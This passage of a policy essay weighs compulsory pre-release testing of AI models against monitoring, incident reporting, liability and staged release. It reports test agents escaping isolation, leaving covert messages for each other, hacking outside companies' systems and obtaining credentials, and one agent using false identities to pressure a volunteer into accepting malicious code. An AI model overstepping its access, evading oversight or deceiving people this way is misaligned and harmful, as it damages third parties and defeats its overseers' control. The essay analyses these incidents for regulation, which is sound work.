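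A short review may also grow longer over the years. Specialists in eight fields told Microsoft that strict testing before release gives strong assurance of safety but can be slow to adapt, and that early choices about such rules are hard to undo. Amodei complains in his essay that medicines typically take seven to eight years to get through regulation, partly because the system assumes most candidates will fail. He wants to relax those rules while introducing new ones for AI, so a law on AI testing should probably include a date for reviewing the law itself.

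Smaller developers would find the tests harder to afford. The $5 million test in the example would cost 1% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 25% for one earning $20 million. Large laboratories already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification, as Axios noted in July. When Amodei published his proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance.

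The usual reply to concerns about the burden on small firms is to exempt them. Anthropic's proposed framework (2026) would cover a developer only if its models take more than 10^25 operations to train and it either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on research and development. Most start-ups would be exempt, including any that built a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic suggests later adding a threshold based on what models can do, which would cover some of those dangerous models but bring back some of the burden.

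### Political and arbitrary refusals

Castro warns that once a company needs the government's permission to release a model, technical decisions become political ones. He asks how Anthropic's recent dispute with the Department of War would have gone if the government could easily have held up all the company's releases. He also compares models to publications, which generally do not need government approval in the United States. The comparison fits a chatbot that writes essays better than it fits an agent that can break into computers.

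Anthropic's framework includes several protections against abuse by the agency. The agency would have to treat models of equal ability alike. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the risk. It might also have to go to court for every penalty, with temporary orders available when a catastrophe was imminent. These limits would make favouritism harder, but they might also prevent the agency from acting when it had good reason to distrust a favourable evaluation.

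A government can make arbitrary decisions without a licensing law, as the export-control order against Claude Fable 5 showed. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal could protect developers better than current law does, if it also limited the use of other laws for the same purpose.

Testing could instead be voluntary. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the president had no authority to compel vetting, but that CAISI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, already had the tools for a voluntary system. Castro likewise wants Congress to give CAISI more money, and notes that most major developers have not objected to government testing. A voluntary system avoids arbitrary refusals, but developers can decline to take part.

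### What a pass leaves out

A pass may make buyers and regulators less careful, especially if the test misses many defects. This risk is greater if developers can choose the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also proposes that compliance give developers no immunity from lawsuits and no presumption in their favour. A company that had ignored other evidence of danger could then not use its certificate as a defence.

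Tests of a model leave out much of what determines whether a product is safe, so Microsoft recommends testing both models and finished systems. Amodei proposes limiting the compulsory tests to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A model's abilities in these areas matter in many settings, so it makes sense to test them before anyone has chosen a use for the model. Product makers would still have to test for ordinary faults, such as invented medical facts.

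### Models released elsewhere

Castro argues that American rules would burden American companies while other countries kept producing powerful models, some of which anyone could download. OpenAI expects that other developers' models, including open ones, will soon match its own models' hacking skills. If so, blocking one American release would only delay the danger.

Delaying attackers' access to a dangerous capability can still be valuable. Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Castro, who opposes prior approval, also wants governments to secure weak computer systems, and extra time helps with that work. The second half of Anthropic's framework proposes stronger defences against biological and cyber attacks, wherever the capability comes from.

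Governments also have some influence over foreign developers. A law can cover every model sold in a country, as the EU's does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed using access to American models and markets to encourage other countries to meet common safety standards. Neither approach would stop people from downloading foreign open-weight models.

### When the test itself does harm

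In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during tests of their hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents meant to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another. They gained access to the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule that applied only to models awaiting release would not have covered that model.

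The design of the test contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have had no solution. They made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents kept trying, and looked for answers on other companies' systems. An OpenAI team had noticed some unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how serious these were.

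OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found the first three of the four incidents in which its models had entered outside companies' systems. In the worst of the three, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The models had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its outside tester. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

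OpenAI also disclosed that its models had broken into a real website during a test run by Irregular. The website had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). If several developers rely on the same tester, one mistake in its methods can affect them all.

Government testers can make mistakes too. In AISI's July incident, one agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

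A law requiring tests would probably mean more tests, more organisations with access to models whose safeguards are off, and more pressure to finish quickly. It could also leave testers unsure who is liable for damage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law when its systems hacked other companies.

These incidents are a stronger argument for strict rules on test environments than for less testing. Developers already run such tests, and a law could require them to isolate the models, monitor each run as it happens and check that every task has a solution. Anthropic proposes that outside testers' security should match the danger of the models they receive. The cost–benefit rule can include the remaining risk. If a test has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage, its expected cost rises by $1 million,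 and the net gain at 60% detection falls from about $20 million to $19 million.

### Monitoring, incident reports, liability and staged release

Several other measures could replace compulsory tests or work alongside them. Each suits different defects.

| Measure | Defects it is most likely to catch | Defects it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Dangerous abilities, common bad tendencies, weak safeguards | Rare failures, planted faults, later changes |
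| Post-release monitoring | Rare failures, faults from updates, problems in new uses | Misuse of downloaded copies, harm too sudden to stop |
| Incident reporting | Faults that several developers share | Harm that nobody notices or traces to AI |
| Liability | Faults that cause provable harm to known victims | Disasters that cost more than the developer can pay |
| Staged release | Failures in ordinary use by the first customers | Faults with secret triggers, misuse by people outside the first group |

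None of these measures deals well with theft of a model or its misuse inside the company. METR recommends better security and earlier tests to address these risks, and notes that a model can be stolen even after it is switched off, because its weights still exist. METR nevertheless considers tests before release necessary.

#### Post-release monitoring

The specialists Microsoft consulted saw a possible trade-off between testing medicines before approval and monitoring them afterwards. An AI regulator with a limited budget would also have to divide it between testing and monitoring.

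The earlier example shows how a regulator might choose between better testing and monitoring after release. If the test detects 60% of serious defects, 2% of all models have one and still pass (5% × 40%). Suppose the regulator can afford either to raise the detection rate to 70% or to monitor released models well enough to halve the harm from missed defects. The better test would save an average of $5 million per model (5% × 10% × $1 billion), while monitoring would save $10 million (2% × $500 million) and so be the better use of the money. But if the harm came so suddenly that monitoring could prevent only a tenth of it, monitoring would save $2 million and the better test would be preferable.

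Monitoring also needs an agreed definition of failure. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that a given score corresponded to the same risk of reoffending in each group. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, so more data from the tool's use could not settle the dispute.

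#### Incident reporting

One company's report can help others, as it did in July. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and identified all three incidents the next day. Anthropic's proposed rules would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

Reportable incidents are difficult to define. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Anthropic's proposed definition includes the theft of a model's weights, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The company's own three incidents involved neither, and probably would not have met the rest of the definition. A useful reporting rule would also have to cover serious near misses.

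#### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, so the developer can act without the government's permission but has a reason to be careful. In the example, a developer that expected to pay for all the harm would gain by running the test with 60% detection, and could choose a better method if it knew of one. The Senate draft would combine a duty of care with the power to block models, as Stan reported. A House Democrat has published a draft that would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

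The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. A company with $100 million in assets faces the same maximum loss from a $100 million accident as from a $10 billion one. Victims may also be unable to prove that a particular model helped the person who attacked them. Compulsory insurance would provide more money for victims and give insurers a reason to check developers' precautions. But insurers would need to measure the risk, and the tests would be one of their main sources of evidence.

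#### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing serious goes wrong. If the first customers use it 300,000 times, they have a 95% chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. The developer can then correct the model before millions of people have it.

However, the first customers may differ from later ones. Anthropic's security partners had no wish to attack anyone, so their experience with Mythos Preview could reveal little about how criminals would use it. Developers of open-weight models can first host the model themselves for a few users, but publishing the weights gives everyone access at once.
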